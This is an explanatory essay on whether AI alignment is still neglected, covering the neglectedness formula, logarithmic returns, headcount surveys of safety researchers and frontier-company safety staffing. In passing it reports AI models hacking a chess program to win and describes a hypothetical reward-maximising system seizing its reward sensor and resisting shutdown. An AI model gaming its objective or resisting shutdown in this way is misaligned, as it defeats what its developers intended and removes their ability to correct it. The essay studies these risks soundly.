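# Whether aligning individual AI systems is still a neglected problem

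## What neglectedness means and why misalignment was called neglected

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues some other goal. Their main worry is that a future system far more capable than people, with a goal nobody chose for it, might resist correction and take control, and that the damage could be permanent. From the mid-2010s, a small group of researchers, donors and career advisers argued that misalignment was among the largest problems in the world and that almost nobody worked on it. Frontier companies (those that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) now employ safety teams. Governments run institutes that test advanced AI or fund research on its safety, and some single grants exceed $100 million. People choosing a career or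 a charity have to judge whether the problem is still neglected, which depends first on what "neglected" means.

In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025), 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, describes a small example of what alignment researchers study. In an experiment, researchers told several AI models to win a game of chess, and some of the models hacked the chess program so that it declared an instant checkmate. This satisfied the literal instruction, but nobody had wanted the models to win that way.

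Single-system alignment means making one AI system reliably do what its developers intend. It excludes a criminal ordering a model to break into a bank, because the harmful aim is a person's, and a market crash caused by many trading programs that each work as their owners meant. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, made a similar distinction for the foundation Open Philanthropy between misalignment risks, which depend on whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which depend on how influential actors respond to advanced AI.

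### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual test for choosing between problems comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the movement's discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed the test around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky judged a cause by its importance, its tractability and its "uncrowdedness". In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned these criteria into quantities that multiply, and 80,000 Hours built its own rankings on his version:

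> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The brackets stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of the problem solved" is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. This leaves good done per extra dollar, and "extra researcher" can replace "extra dollar".

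Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 100 units of good, that a 10% increase in resources solves 1% of the problem, and that the field spends $10 million a year. An extra $100,000 then raises spending by 1%, which solves 0.1% of the problem and does 10 units of good. If the field instead spent $100 million a year and everything else stayed the same, the extra $100,000 would raise spending by only 0.1% and do 1 unit of good.

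In ordinary speech, a neglected problem is one that gets little attention for its size. The formula counts size under importance, so neglectedness depends only on how much other people already put into the problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* converts that amount into a score. A field with one full-time worker or $100,000 a year gets 12 points, a field with 100 workers or $10 million gets 8, and a field with 10,000 workers or $1 billion gets 4. Tenfold growth lowers the score by two points, and if staff and money give different scores, the lower one counts. The scale has no threshold for calling a problem neglected.

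*Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the EA Forum, objects that because the inner quantities cancel, any other numbers could replace them without changing the answer. This is algebraically correct. The formula is an identity that holds for every problem, so it cannot show that crowded problems are worse to work on. 80,000 Hours defends the formula on practical grounds, because good done per dollar is hard to estimate directly and the parts are easier. But the parts favour uncrowded problems only with a further premise about returns, that tractability holds roughly steady as a field grows. If tractability rose in step with resources, crowding would make no difference.

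### Why the next researcher is worth k/R

The premise that most people in this debate use is that progress grows with the logarithm of resources. Write R for the resources already in the field, k for a constant that reflects how well the problem responds to effort, and P for progress:

> P(R) = k ln R + constant
>
> dP/dR = k/R

The second line is the slope of the first, so it gives the marginal value of resources, which is what the next unit adds rather than the average one. In a field of 100 researchers the next one adds about k/100, and in a field of 1,000 about k/1,000. A doubling adds k ln 2 at any size, so going from 100 researchers to 200 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A comment under the essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) connects this to the formula. Tractability is proportional to R times the slope, and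 R × k/R is k, so tractability stays the same as the field grows. The whole effect of crowding is therefore in the neglectedness bracket.

Cotton-Barratt argued that the way problems vary in difficulty makes progress grow as the logarithm of effort, rather than along some other curve that flattens out. A field might have ten problems that take about one person-year each, ten that take ten person-years and ten that take a hundred. Researchers who start with the easy ones would spend 10 person-years on the first batch, 100 on the next and 1,000 on the last. If hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, solving each batch does about the same amount of good. Progress is then logarithmic, because each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same amount.

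The result does not depend on people picking problems well. One of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models spreads effort evenly over 100 problems of equal benefit, regardless of difficulty, with each problem 5% harder than the last. In that model, a unit of effort was worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200, compared with a fifth under a strict logarithmic rule. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also reports support for the pattern in data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research, among other areas. Alignment has no such record, because researchers have no agreed measure of how much of the problem they have solved. Logarithmic returns are therefore a starting assumption for alignment until better evidence is available.

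### Where the rule fails

The first people to work on a problem often achieve little, because nobody has worked out which questions are worth asking, no organisation exists to employ newcomers, and no senior people can train them. Yet k/R grows without limit as R approaches zero, which would make the first person to work on any problem almost infinitely valuable. One commenter under the 2022 tractability essay had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, and gave it up after finding no organisation to fund. In fields that small, the tenth researcher may add more than the third. 80,000 Hours says returns might increase at very small scales, but is unsure, since early work also reveals whether a problem is worth more effort. If returns did increase in the early years of alignment research, the field's first growth made it less neglected while increasing what an additional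 researcher could contribute.

Other problems need a minimum effort before work on them achieves anything. Another comment under the same essay gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have given anyone an appreciable chance of supplying the world, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. *Against neglectedness* puts safe AI in a related class of problems, where work is useful only once someone completes the whole solution. If an almost correct design is as deadly as a wrong one, nine tenths of a solution is useless by itself, and the first hour of work matters as much as the last.

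That objection is weaker when nobody knows how much work the whole problem will take. Suppose alignment needs somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years, and each order of magnitude in between is equally likely. Then every doubling of total effort adds about 10 percentage points (ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000) to the chance of success, so expected progress is logarithmic again, even though actual progress will come in one jump. A threshold therefore invalidates the k/R rule mainly when people know roughly where it lies, as they did with vaccines. Views on alignment range from those of researchers who see several promising approaches to those of people who think the problem is practically unsolvable unless AI development stops.

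Deadlines change what R stands for. Alignment work helps only if people finish it before someone builds the system that needs it, so R should include all the effort that will go in before that date, including the effort of researchers who have not yet joined. 80,000 Hours has no general method for this, but suggests looking at where resources are heading as well as where they are now. If hundreds of people are about to enter a field, judging by its current head count would overestimate the value of one more. And if a method takes ten years to mature but the dangerous system arrives in five, another researcher on that method adds nothing, however few people work in the field.

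A low head count can also be misleading when other people have good reasons to stay away, or when they are solving the problem under another name. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, whose causes few institutes study directly, though much of biomedical research contributes indirectly. The organisation usually counts only direct effort and tries to correct for indirect effort by lowering its estimate of tractability. For misalignment that correction could be large, because a company that sells an AI model needs it to follow instructions and will pay for a lot of work on this, whether or not anyone there worries about catastrophe.

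### The case as its proponents made it

The AI safety field was tiny in 2014. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar for AI Impacts, put that year's spending at $1.75 million, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, Peter (2016) recalled Yudkowsky complaining in 2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Peter found the complaint somewhat plausible for its time. He credited much of the later change to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

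Spending grew quickly from that low base. Farquhar estimated it at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some explicit safety programme. The groups were still very small. At the end of 2016 MIRI, the largest technical one, had 7 research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of 3 or 4 full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. Farquhar included only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, and left out mainstream computer science on topics such as verification, some of which might have proved relevant. He also warned that the spending figures overstated the growth, because several researchers had moved from nonprofits to companies, where they cost far more and did not necessarily get more done.

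In 2016, Karnofsky applied his own criteria to the problem in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution within 20 years at 10% or more. He gave the example of a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward. If it became capable enough, it could seize the sensor that reports the reward, fix the reading at its maximum and try to prevent anyone from shutting it down. This would be a correct solution to the problem its designers had formally set. Karnofsky did not think a global accident of this sort was very likely overall, since he expected people to take precautions. He based his argument on the stakes and on how few people were preparing.

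Karnofsky called the cause "highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists", and explained why. Machine learning researchers had little incentive within their field to study such risks, and the few organisations that did study them had little contact with experienced people in the field. Government funders appeared to be heavily constrained, and Elon Musk was the only large private funder he knew of. For years Karnofsky's main doubt had been whether the problem was tractable. He overcame it partly because he had come across technical problems that seemed worth working on immediately.

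80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and its 2022 problem profile, Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, brought the argument to many people choosing careers. Hilton guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century was 10%, and noted that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%. He estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. He also estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked directly on the problem, two thirds of them on technical research and the rest on strategy, policy and advocacy. He excluded people still training for the work and his own time writing about it, but even with this strict count, his 90% interval ran from about 100 people to about 1,500.

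In *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risks from AI*, posted in January 2023, Hilton raised the figure to 400 full-time equivalents (one FTE is one person's full working time), with an interval from 200 to 1,000. He combined three estimates, one of them adapted from a head count by Stephen McAleese. Their averages for technical research alone were 196, 267 and 580, a threefold difference between counts of the same field. Hilton said the rise from 300 reflected a better estimate, not growth in the field.

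Later in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who went on to work at OpenAI, made a sharper version of the argument. He wrote that AI safety was not the crowded, well-funded cause that an outsider might take it for from the news, though he had once thought it was. He accepted an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers as plausible, if generous, and put the number of machine learning researchers at 100,000 or more, since 30,000 people had attended a single conference in 2021. That is more than 300 machine learning researchers for every safety researcher. At OpenAI, he wrote, about 7 of some 400 staff worked on the scalable alignment team.

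By scalable alignment, Aschenbrenner meant aligning systems that surpass humans, and his complaint here was about more than the number of researchers. Companies were training their models with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. He asked readers to imagine a future model that designs its own successor in hundreds of thousands of lines of code and supplies a safety method for it that is too complex for any human to check. Human ratings would then be useless. He found some researchers doing abstract theory, some studying the inner workings of models, and others refining techniques that he expected to fail on superhuman systems. He thought the most realistic plan was scalable oversight, though even that seemed too improvised to him. Scalable oversight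 means methods that let weaker judges, human or AI, give correct training signals to a more capable system.

He argued that the failure to solve alignment so far was little evidence that it could not be solved, because the same amount of effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4. He wanted billion-dollar projects staffed by the best machine-learning researchers.

His ratios are rougher than they look. Many of those 100,000 researchers worked on things like medical imaging or product recommendations and did little to bring superhuman AI closer. The OpenAI figure compares one team with the whole company, including staff who did no research. But even if only a tenth of the 100,000 are counted, there are still about 33 for each technical safety researcher. The part of his argument about what people worked on doesn't depend on the ratios, and it could still hold in a larger field if the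 newcomers chose the same kinds of work.

### Three claims inside "uniquely neglected"

People who call misalignment uniquely neglected may mean that few people work on it, that few do so relative to the stakes or the scale of work on AI capabilities, or that fewer work on it than on comparable problems. Proponents mostly did not distinguish these claims, which did little harm while the field was tiny, but now one claim can be true while another is false.

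Head counts and budgets measure whether few people work on misalignment in absolute terms. This is the R in k/R, so it bears most directly on what another researcher would add. It is also the claim that goes out of date fastest, and it depends heavily on who is counted. Hilton's 300 in 2022 included people in policy and advocacy, while Aschenbrenner's 300 a few months later were all technical researchers, but both figures were cited as the size of the field.

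Saying that the field is small for the stakes requires a headcount, an estimate of the risk, and some idea of how much effort would be adequate. One reply under Hilton's 2023 post suggested a few thousand FTE as a bare minimum, based on what similar problems had needed in the past. Comparisons with capabilities work are easier to make but harder to interpret, because the number of capabilities researchers is not in k/R. If that number doubled while alignment stayed the same size, the formula would give the next alignment researcher the same value as before. Capabilities work matters because it can bring the deadline closer or make the systems harder to align. Aschenbrenner's 300 to one ratio is therefore a reason for alarm about the race between capabilities and alignment, and only indirectly a measure of what one more person could do.

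Comparing misalignment with other problems requires figures gathered in the same way and at the same breadth for each. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as malaria does beside global health, and that estimates of a problem's size and workforce must cover the same problem. Dividing the danger from AI as a whole by the staff of a few alignment teams would break that rule. 80,000 Hours usually compares AI risk with environmental work. In 2025 it estimated that a few thousand people worked on major risks from AI, while a single environmental organisation, the Nature Conservancy, had 3,000 to 4,000 employees. That is decent evidence that AI risk was less crowded than environmental protection, but misalignment is not uniquely neglected. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* (2026) puts the number of people working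 on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and the number working on many other risks in the tens.

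## How many people work on AI safety

Applying the k/R rule requires a value for R, but nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety. The available figures come from listing organisations and guessing how many staff at each do relevant work. Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed estimates of this kind, about 400 full-time equivalents in a 2022 survey and about 1,100 in a second survey in September 2025.

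### How McAleese counts

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is based on a spreadsheet of every technical AI safety organisation he could find. It lists each organisation's founding year, closing year if it had shut, research category and estimated number of full-time equivalent staff (FTEs). He found organisations with an AI research tool and then visited their websites himself. He estimated FTEs by looking at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's publications, then making what he called an intuitive guess. He added up the FTEs of all organisations active in each year since 2010 and fitted a curve to the totals. He did the same for non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy.

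His 2022 survey found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs). The 2025 figures were about 600 and 500. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with the number of organisations growing by 24% a year and FTEs by 21%. His 2022 curve predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 120 fewer than he found.

The 2025 post has three different totals for the technical field. The rows of its table add up to 629 FTEs. Three of the listed groups, with 25 FTEs between them, had closed by 2025 (the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI's technical research and a group at New York University). Without these the total is 604, which McAleese rounds to 600. The foot of the table still has 645, which is left over from a first version that listed the nonprofit Apart Research twice, at 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30 after a reader pointed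 this out. The 645 was slightly wrong even in the first version, whose rows add up to 649. The non-technical figures also differ, with 49 organisations and 500 FTEs in the text but 45 and 489 in the table, probably because he added a few organisations later. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

McAleese gives the three largest categories as miscellaneous technical research, the safety of large language models, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Adding up the full-time-equivalent staff of the active organisations in his table gives a slightly different ranking: 190 in the miscellaneous category, 122 in interpretability, 100 in evaluations (tests of what models can do and tend to do) and 82 in language model safety. He assigns each organisation to only one category, so the 122 include all 40 people he attributed to Anthropic, whatever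 they were working on. He also told a reader that the technical list covers misuse as well as misalignment, so the 600 is broader than single-system alignment.

### Where the count goes wrong

McAleese used each organisation's 2025 size for every year since its founding. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in both 2010 and 2016, though Farquhar had found 3 or 4 there in 2016. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015. McAleese's graph showed about 50 for that year, which he agreed was too high.

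This affects the growth rate more than the 2025 total. The model assumes that organisations never grow, so the 21% annual growth comes only from organisations opening and closing. On these assumptions, the table gives 386 technical FTEs in 2022 and growth of only 16% a year from then to 2025. In the 2022 survey, McAleese instead assumed that each organisation starts with one person and grows linearly to its current size. Applying that assumption to the 2025 table gives about 160 FTEs in 2022 and growth of 56% a year.

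Comparing the totals of the two surveys, 300 and 604, avoids both rules and gives growth of 26% a year, but this comparison has problems too. The 2022 total included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees outside the listed organisations. The 2025 survey has no such group, which makes growth look too slow, but McAleese also searched more thoroughly that year, which has the opposite effect. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the technical field had about 30 people in 2017 and 100 in 2022, which is growth of 27% a year. About 25% a year seems a fair guess.

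A university researcher who works on technical safety objected that McAleese's 2025 total counted people at AI safety organisations, which is a smaller group than people working on AI safety. The researcher suggested also looking at places such as Chinese research institutes and American university programmes on "responsible AI". McAleese accepted the point. Someone who spends half the week testing models on ordinary benchmarks and the other half on new alignment methods should count as half an FTE, but the survey leaves them out. Some readers also thought his figures for frontier companies looked low, since he inferred them largely from published research.

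Work outside the dedicated organisations may now make up most of the field. One tracker of AI safety papers found 9 for 2019 and linked 5 of them to a safety organisation or funder it follows. For 2026 it could link only 150 of 954. Many of the people who wrote the other 804 papers presumably spend most of their time on something else, so paper counts don't translate directly into FTEs. But the fall in the linked share suggests that a list of organisations misses a growing share of the field.

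Some entries are too high, mostly on the non-technical side. McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, at 25 FTEs. A researcher there replied that this figure covers work on a very broad range of governance, ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of that work bears on the risks of transformative AI. In 2022, a critic had similarly argued that the non-technical count should be about 55 instead of 93, and McAleese cut the centre's entry to 4. Its rise from 4 to 25 between the surveys must be at least partly due to looser counting, so the figure of fivefold growth in non-technical work is unreliable. Some of the growth was surely real, since the number of researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, rose from 45 to more than 300 over the same period.

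Another reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. The 2022 survey showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the 2025 survey showed more than 100 for that year. The reader inferred that McAleese kept finding people who had already been in the field for years. If he was still missing people at that rate, the true number of technical FTEs was 50 to 100% higher than the 2025 count, or 900 to 1,200.

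McAleese answered that he had added organisations, but had also changed the rule for projecting their size back in time. The rule change alone is enough to explain the 2016 revision. Under the old rule, the 2025 table gives about 35 people for 2016, which is also below 50. So the revisions are weak evidence that the count is too low. The missing academics and part-timers are much better evidence, though they don't yield a number.

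### Wider and narrower estimates

A 2026 policy brief for French officials puts the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at 1,250. That figure is McAleese's 1,100 plus 100 people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and 50 at Safeguarded AI, a British research programme on mathematical guarantees of safety. McAleese had already counted 75 people at the institute, so the addition is right only if about 175 people there were doing this work. Calling all 1,250 people "researchers" is also imprecise, since McAleese's non-technical list includes campaigners. Nearly nine tenths of the brief's total comes from McAleese's survey, so the brief isn't an independent check on it.

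80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 is probably an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. Its own estimate is a few thousand, which isn't limited to people working on AI systems that seek power. It repeated this figure in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* in February 2026. It doesn't show how it reached the number in either place, so the estimate is an informed opinion about how many people McAleese's list misses. Todd is similarly confident, from knowing the organisations, that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions), but that these had not been published.

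The count also depends heavily on whether it includes support staff. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* reports that in January 2023 Hilton estimated that 400 people worked directly on the problem, and 80,000 Hours guessed, with high uncertainty, that another 800 were in complementary roles. Including them would triple the total to 1,200.

The narrowest estimate here is a few hundred people doing "direct alignment work", from a commenter on *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post about work on superintelligence.

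| Estimate | Date | Whom it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's first survey | 2022 | Full-time work on existential risk from AI | 300 technical, 100 non-technical |
| 80,000 Hours | January 2023 | Direct work on existential risk from AI | 400, plus about 800 in complementary roles |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | September 2025 | People at recognised AI safety organisations | 604 technical, about 500 non-technical |
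| A reader's correction to that survey | 2025 | Technical work, including people the survey missed | 900 to 1,200 |
| Policy brief for French officials | 2026 | McAleese's total plus 150 people at two British bodies | 1,250 |
| 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | Anyone focused on the most important risks from advanced AI | A few thousand |
| 80,000 Hours' ranking of problems | 2026 | Alignment and control | About 1,000 |
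| Todd | Undated | Misalignment | Thousands |
| Comment under *PSA* | June 2026 | Direct alignment research | A few hundred |

Most of the spread comes from the third column. Someone who studies how to stop criminals from misusing a model belongs in the 604 but not in the few hundred, and a policy analyst at a general think tank may belong only in the few thousand. The estimates also disagree somewhat, since Todd's "thousands" and the 1,000 in the 80,000 Hours ranking are for nearly the same work. For technical work on misalignment, 600 is probably too low if part-time and academic work counts, and no published evidence supports a figure much above 2,000.

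McAleese's survey is also more than a year old. With growth of 21% a year, his technical count of 604 would have reached about 730 by September 2026. Growth may have been much faster, because 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete technical training fellowships in 2026. MATS, one of the most prestigious fellowships, reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work on AI safety. Other programmes probably place a smaller share of their fellows, and the organisations that hire them are short of senior staff to supervise them. But if only a quarter of the 2026 fellows found full-time safety jobs, that would be 500 to 600 people, almost as many as McAleese counted.

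### Is a thousand people a small number?

In the discussion of the 2025 survey, McAleese compared the field with large technical projects. He put the Human Genome Project at about 3,000 researchers, the fusion experiment ITER at about 2,000 engineers and scientists, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine at about 2,000 researchers plus 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics. He took this as a sign that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader replied that having too few people would be a far worse mistake than having too many.

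The figures are rough, since McAleese got them from ChatGPT with web search, and he noted that a different choice of examples could support almost any conclusion. Examples range from the law of gravitation, which took one person, Newton, to the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000. The projects in his main comparison also had an agreed test of success, which alignment lacks. Genome researchers, for example, knew how many base pairs remained to be sequenced. On his numbers, though, the technical field in 2025 was within a factor of about three to five of these projects in size, unlike the handful of people at MIRI and Oxford in 2014.

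Head counts also ignore differences in productivity. A reader of the 2022 survey cited Price's law, a rule of thumb that half of a field's output comes from the square root of its members. By that rule, the group producing half the output would have grown by two thirds, from 20 people to 33, while the field nearly tripled, from 400 to 1,100. McAleese's own data pointed to a more favourable pattern. On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, the number of people with X posts was roughly proportional to 1/X^2.3. If that curve keeps its shape as the field grows, doubling the number of contributors also doubles the number of prolific ones. But posts are a poor measure of progress, and neither rule shows whether the newcomers' work is as good.

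Under the k/R rule, a newcomer to a field of 1,100 people adds about 36% of what the same person would have added to a field of 400. For the technical part of the field alone, it is about 50%. These percentages still hold if both surveys missed the same fraction of people. If the 2025 survey missed a larger fraction, as the papers suggest, the value of one more person has fallen further than these percentages imply.

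### Growth beside capabilities research

Safety research can grow quickly and still become a smaller part of AI research. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought this was happening because capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety. The reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, the more than tripling of staff at both Anthropic and DeepMind, and a doubling in the number of machine learning papers roughly every two years.

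Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, and that the first group grows by 21% a year and the second by 35%. After t years:

> safety researchers = 1,000 × 1.21^t
>
> capabilities researchers = 20,000 × 1.35^t
>
> safety ÷ capabilities = 0.05 × (1.21 ÷ 1.35)^t ≈ 0.05 × 0.90^t

Over 5.8 years, the number of AI safety researchers has tripled to about 3,000, while the number of capabilities researchers has grown by a factor of 5.7, to about 114,000. The ratio has gone from one safety researcher for every 20 capabilities researchers to one for every 38.

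The growth rates are very uncertain. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold in four years, or 78% a year, but that includes salespeople, lawyers and safety researchers. The number of papers doubled every two years, or 41% a year, but many of them have little to do with frontier AI. Neither figure measures growth in the number of capabilities researchers. The 21% growth rate for safety is probably too low, because McAleese's model leaves out growth within organisations. If safety grew by 26% a year and capabilities by 30%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would fall by only 3% a year, well within the error of either estimate.

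Safety's share of AI publications appears to be growing. According to the brief for French officials, AI safety in a broad sense made up 3.3% of AI publications in 2023, and a preliminary and highly uncertain estimate for 2025 is 7.5%. This could be true even if safety organisations are growing more slowly than AI companies, because researchers elsewhere may be taking up safety topics and companies may be publishing less of their capabilities work.

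The size of the gap depends on who counts as a capabilities researcher. The brief compares its figure of 1,250 safety researchers with more than 17,000 employees of frontier companies, a ratio of 1 to 14. It also gives a worldwide ratio of at most 1 to 300, based on an estimate, about nine years old, of the number of AI researchers and engineers. Both ratios are rough for the same reasons as Aschenbrenner's. By either ratio, safety researchers are a small minority of the people in AI, but the evidence doesn't show whether that minority is shrinking.

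## What frontier companies commit and how long it lasts

McAleese's 2025 count of 604 technical researchers included 85 at three leading frontier companies, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Six months later, a Bloomberg columnist's figure for the same three companies and one other was more than four times as high. Neither head count measures how long the work will last, and a company can end a safety programme as quickly as it started it.

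### Who counts as safety staff

Columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, gives her figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Olson called her figures a rough estimate. According to the digest, she did not disclose her method or define a safety role, so her total could include alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, staff who deal with abusive users, and policy advisers. The number of safety staff also varies widely by company, from about 200 at OpenAI to two or three at xAI.

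Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, also put the OpenAI figure at about 200 during the 2026 court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, he described a safety systems team that works on guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team that handles the company's framework for catastrophic risks, and an alignment team that helps train models to act in line with human values. He also described a model policy team that writes the document setting out how models should behave, and other teams that carry out investigations.

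Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported in 2024 that their teams for aligning highly capable AI and for frontier safety had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, almost doubling in under two years. When a reader asked about the teams' size, one researcher said any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. That range excluded people working on the safety of current products or on resistance to adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail). McAleese's figure of 30 for 2025 matches the low end of this 2024 range. With one more year of growth at 37%, the range would have been about 40 to 70.

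| Company | Source and date | Whom it includes | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | McAleese, September 2025 | Full-time technical safety research | 15 |
| OpenAI | Kolter, 2026 | Guardrails, evaluations, preparedness, alignment, model policy, investigations | About 200 |
| Google DeepMind | Its safety researchers, 2024 | Alignment and frontier safety, without present-day product safety | 30 to 50 |
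| Google DeepMind | McAleese, September 2025 | Full-time technical safety research | 30 |
| Anthropic | McAleese, September 2025 | Full-time technical safety research | 40 |
| xAI | Mentat, 2026 | Undefined | 2 or 3 |
| All four | Olson, March 2026 | Undefined | About 373 |

### From 85 to 373

Some of the difference between McAleese and Olson is simply growth. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports growth rates that the data company Zeki worked out from public information on research and engineering staff. They are 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind. If safety teams grew as fast as the rest of the research staff in the six months between the two counts, McAleese's figures would become:

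> OpenAI: 15 × 1.97^0.5 ≈ 21
>
> Anthropic: 40 × 2.52^0.5 ≈ 63
>
> Google DeepMind: 30 × 1.27^0.5 ≈ 34
>
> total ≈ 118

Without xAI's two or three people, Olson's total is about 370, which is 285 more than McAleese's 85. Growth accounts for 33 of those 285, or about 12%. For growth to explain the whole gap, the safety teams would have had to more than quadruple in six months, a rate of about 19-fold a year.

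Differences in whom the two counts include explain the other 252 people, or 88% of the gap. OpenAI alone accounts for about 179 of them (200 minus 21). Going by Kolter's list, most of these people probably work on misuse and product safety, which McAleese's figure for OpenAI mostly leaves out. Guardrails largely stop users from getting harmful help, and preparedness covers dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. But some evaluations look for deception by the model itself, and a document on intended behaviour is also part of single-system alignment, since it says what developers intend. Nobody outside OpenAI can divide the 179 exactly without knowing the size of each team. McAleese may also have missed alignment researchers there. If he missed half, the adjusted figure for OpenAI would be 42, and broader definitions would still account for 158 people.

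If Olson used about 200 for OpenAI, her total included about 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared with 97 in the adjusted version of McAleese's count. Unlike the gap for OpenAI, this gap of 73 is small enough that it could be largely researchers he missed, since he relied mostly on published research.

The three companies probably had between 120 and 370 people working on single-system alignment in March 2026. The lower half of that range is more likely, because most of the groups on Kolter's list mainly do other work. Even 120 people would be a large share of the technical field by McAleese's count, and 370 would be more than half.

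The 3.4% figure is less informative because, like Aschenbrenner's figure for OpenAI, it measures safety staff as a share of all employees, which can fall simply because a company hires more people for sales. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, analysed the companies' job advertisements and found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

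Zeki's growth rates are a more useful standard. To keep safety staff at a constant share of research and engineering staff, OpenAI would have to almost double their number every year, and Anthropic would have to multiply its own by two and a half. Google DeepMind's safety teams, growing at 37 to 39%, outpaced its research staff as a whole in 2023 and 2024. There is no comparable series for OpenAI because McAleese's 15 and Kolter's 200 measure different things.

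### The computing power promised to Superalignment

Researchers who study large models also need computing power, or compute, and they compete for it with colleagues who want to train the next product. The best-known attempt to reserve some for research is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

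OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then to run it on a vast scale. To make that system trustworthy, the team would train it with scalable oversight, automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its methods caught them. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over the following four years, in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

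OpenAI promised a fixed amount, 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which is less than the "20% of OpenAI's compute" that people often remember. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by then and its total tripled each year. Three years later it would have 2,700 units. Twenty units a year would then be 0.7% of the total, and 20 units spread evenly over four years, or five a year, would be less than 0.2%. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem rather than to one team, and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work elsewhere in the company towards the 20%.

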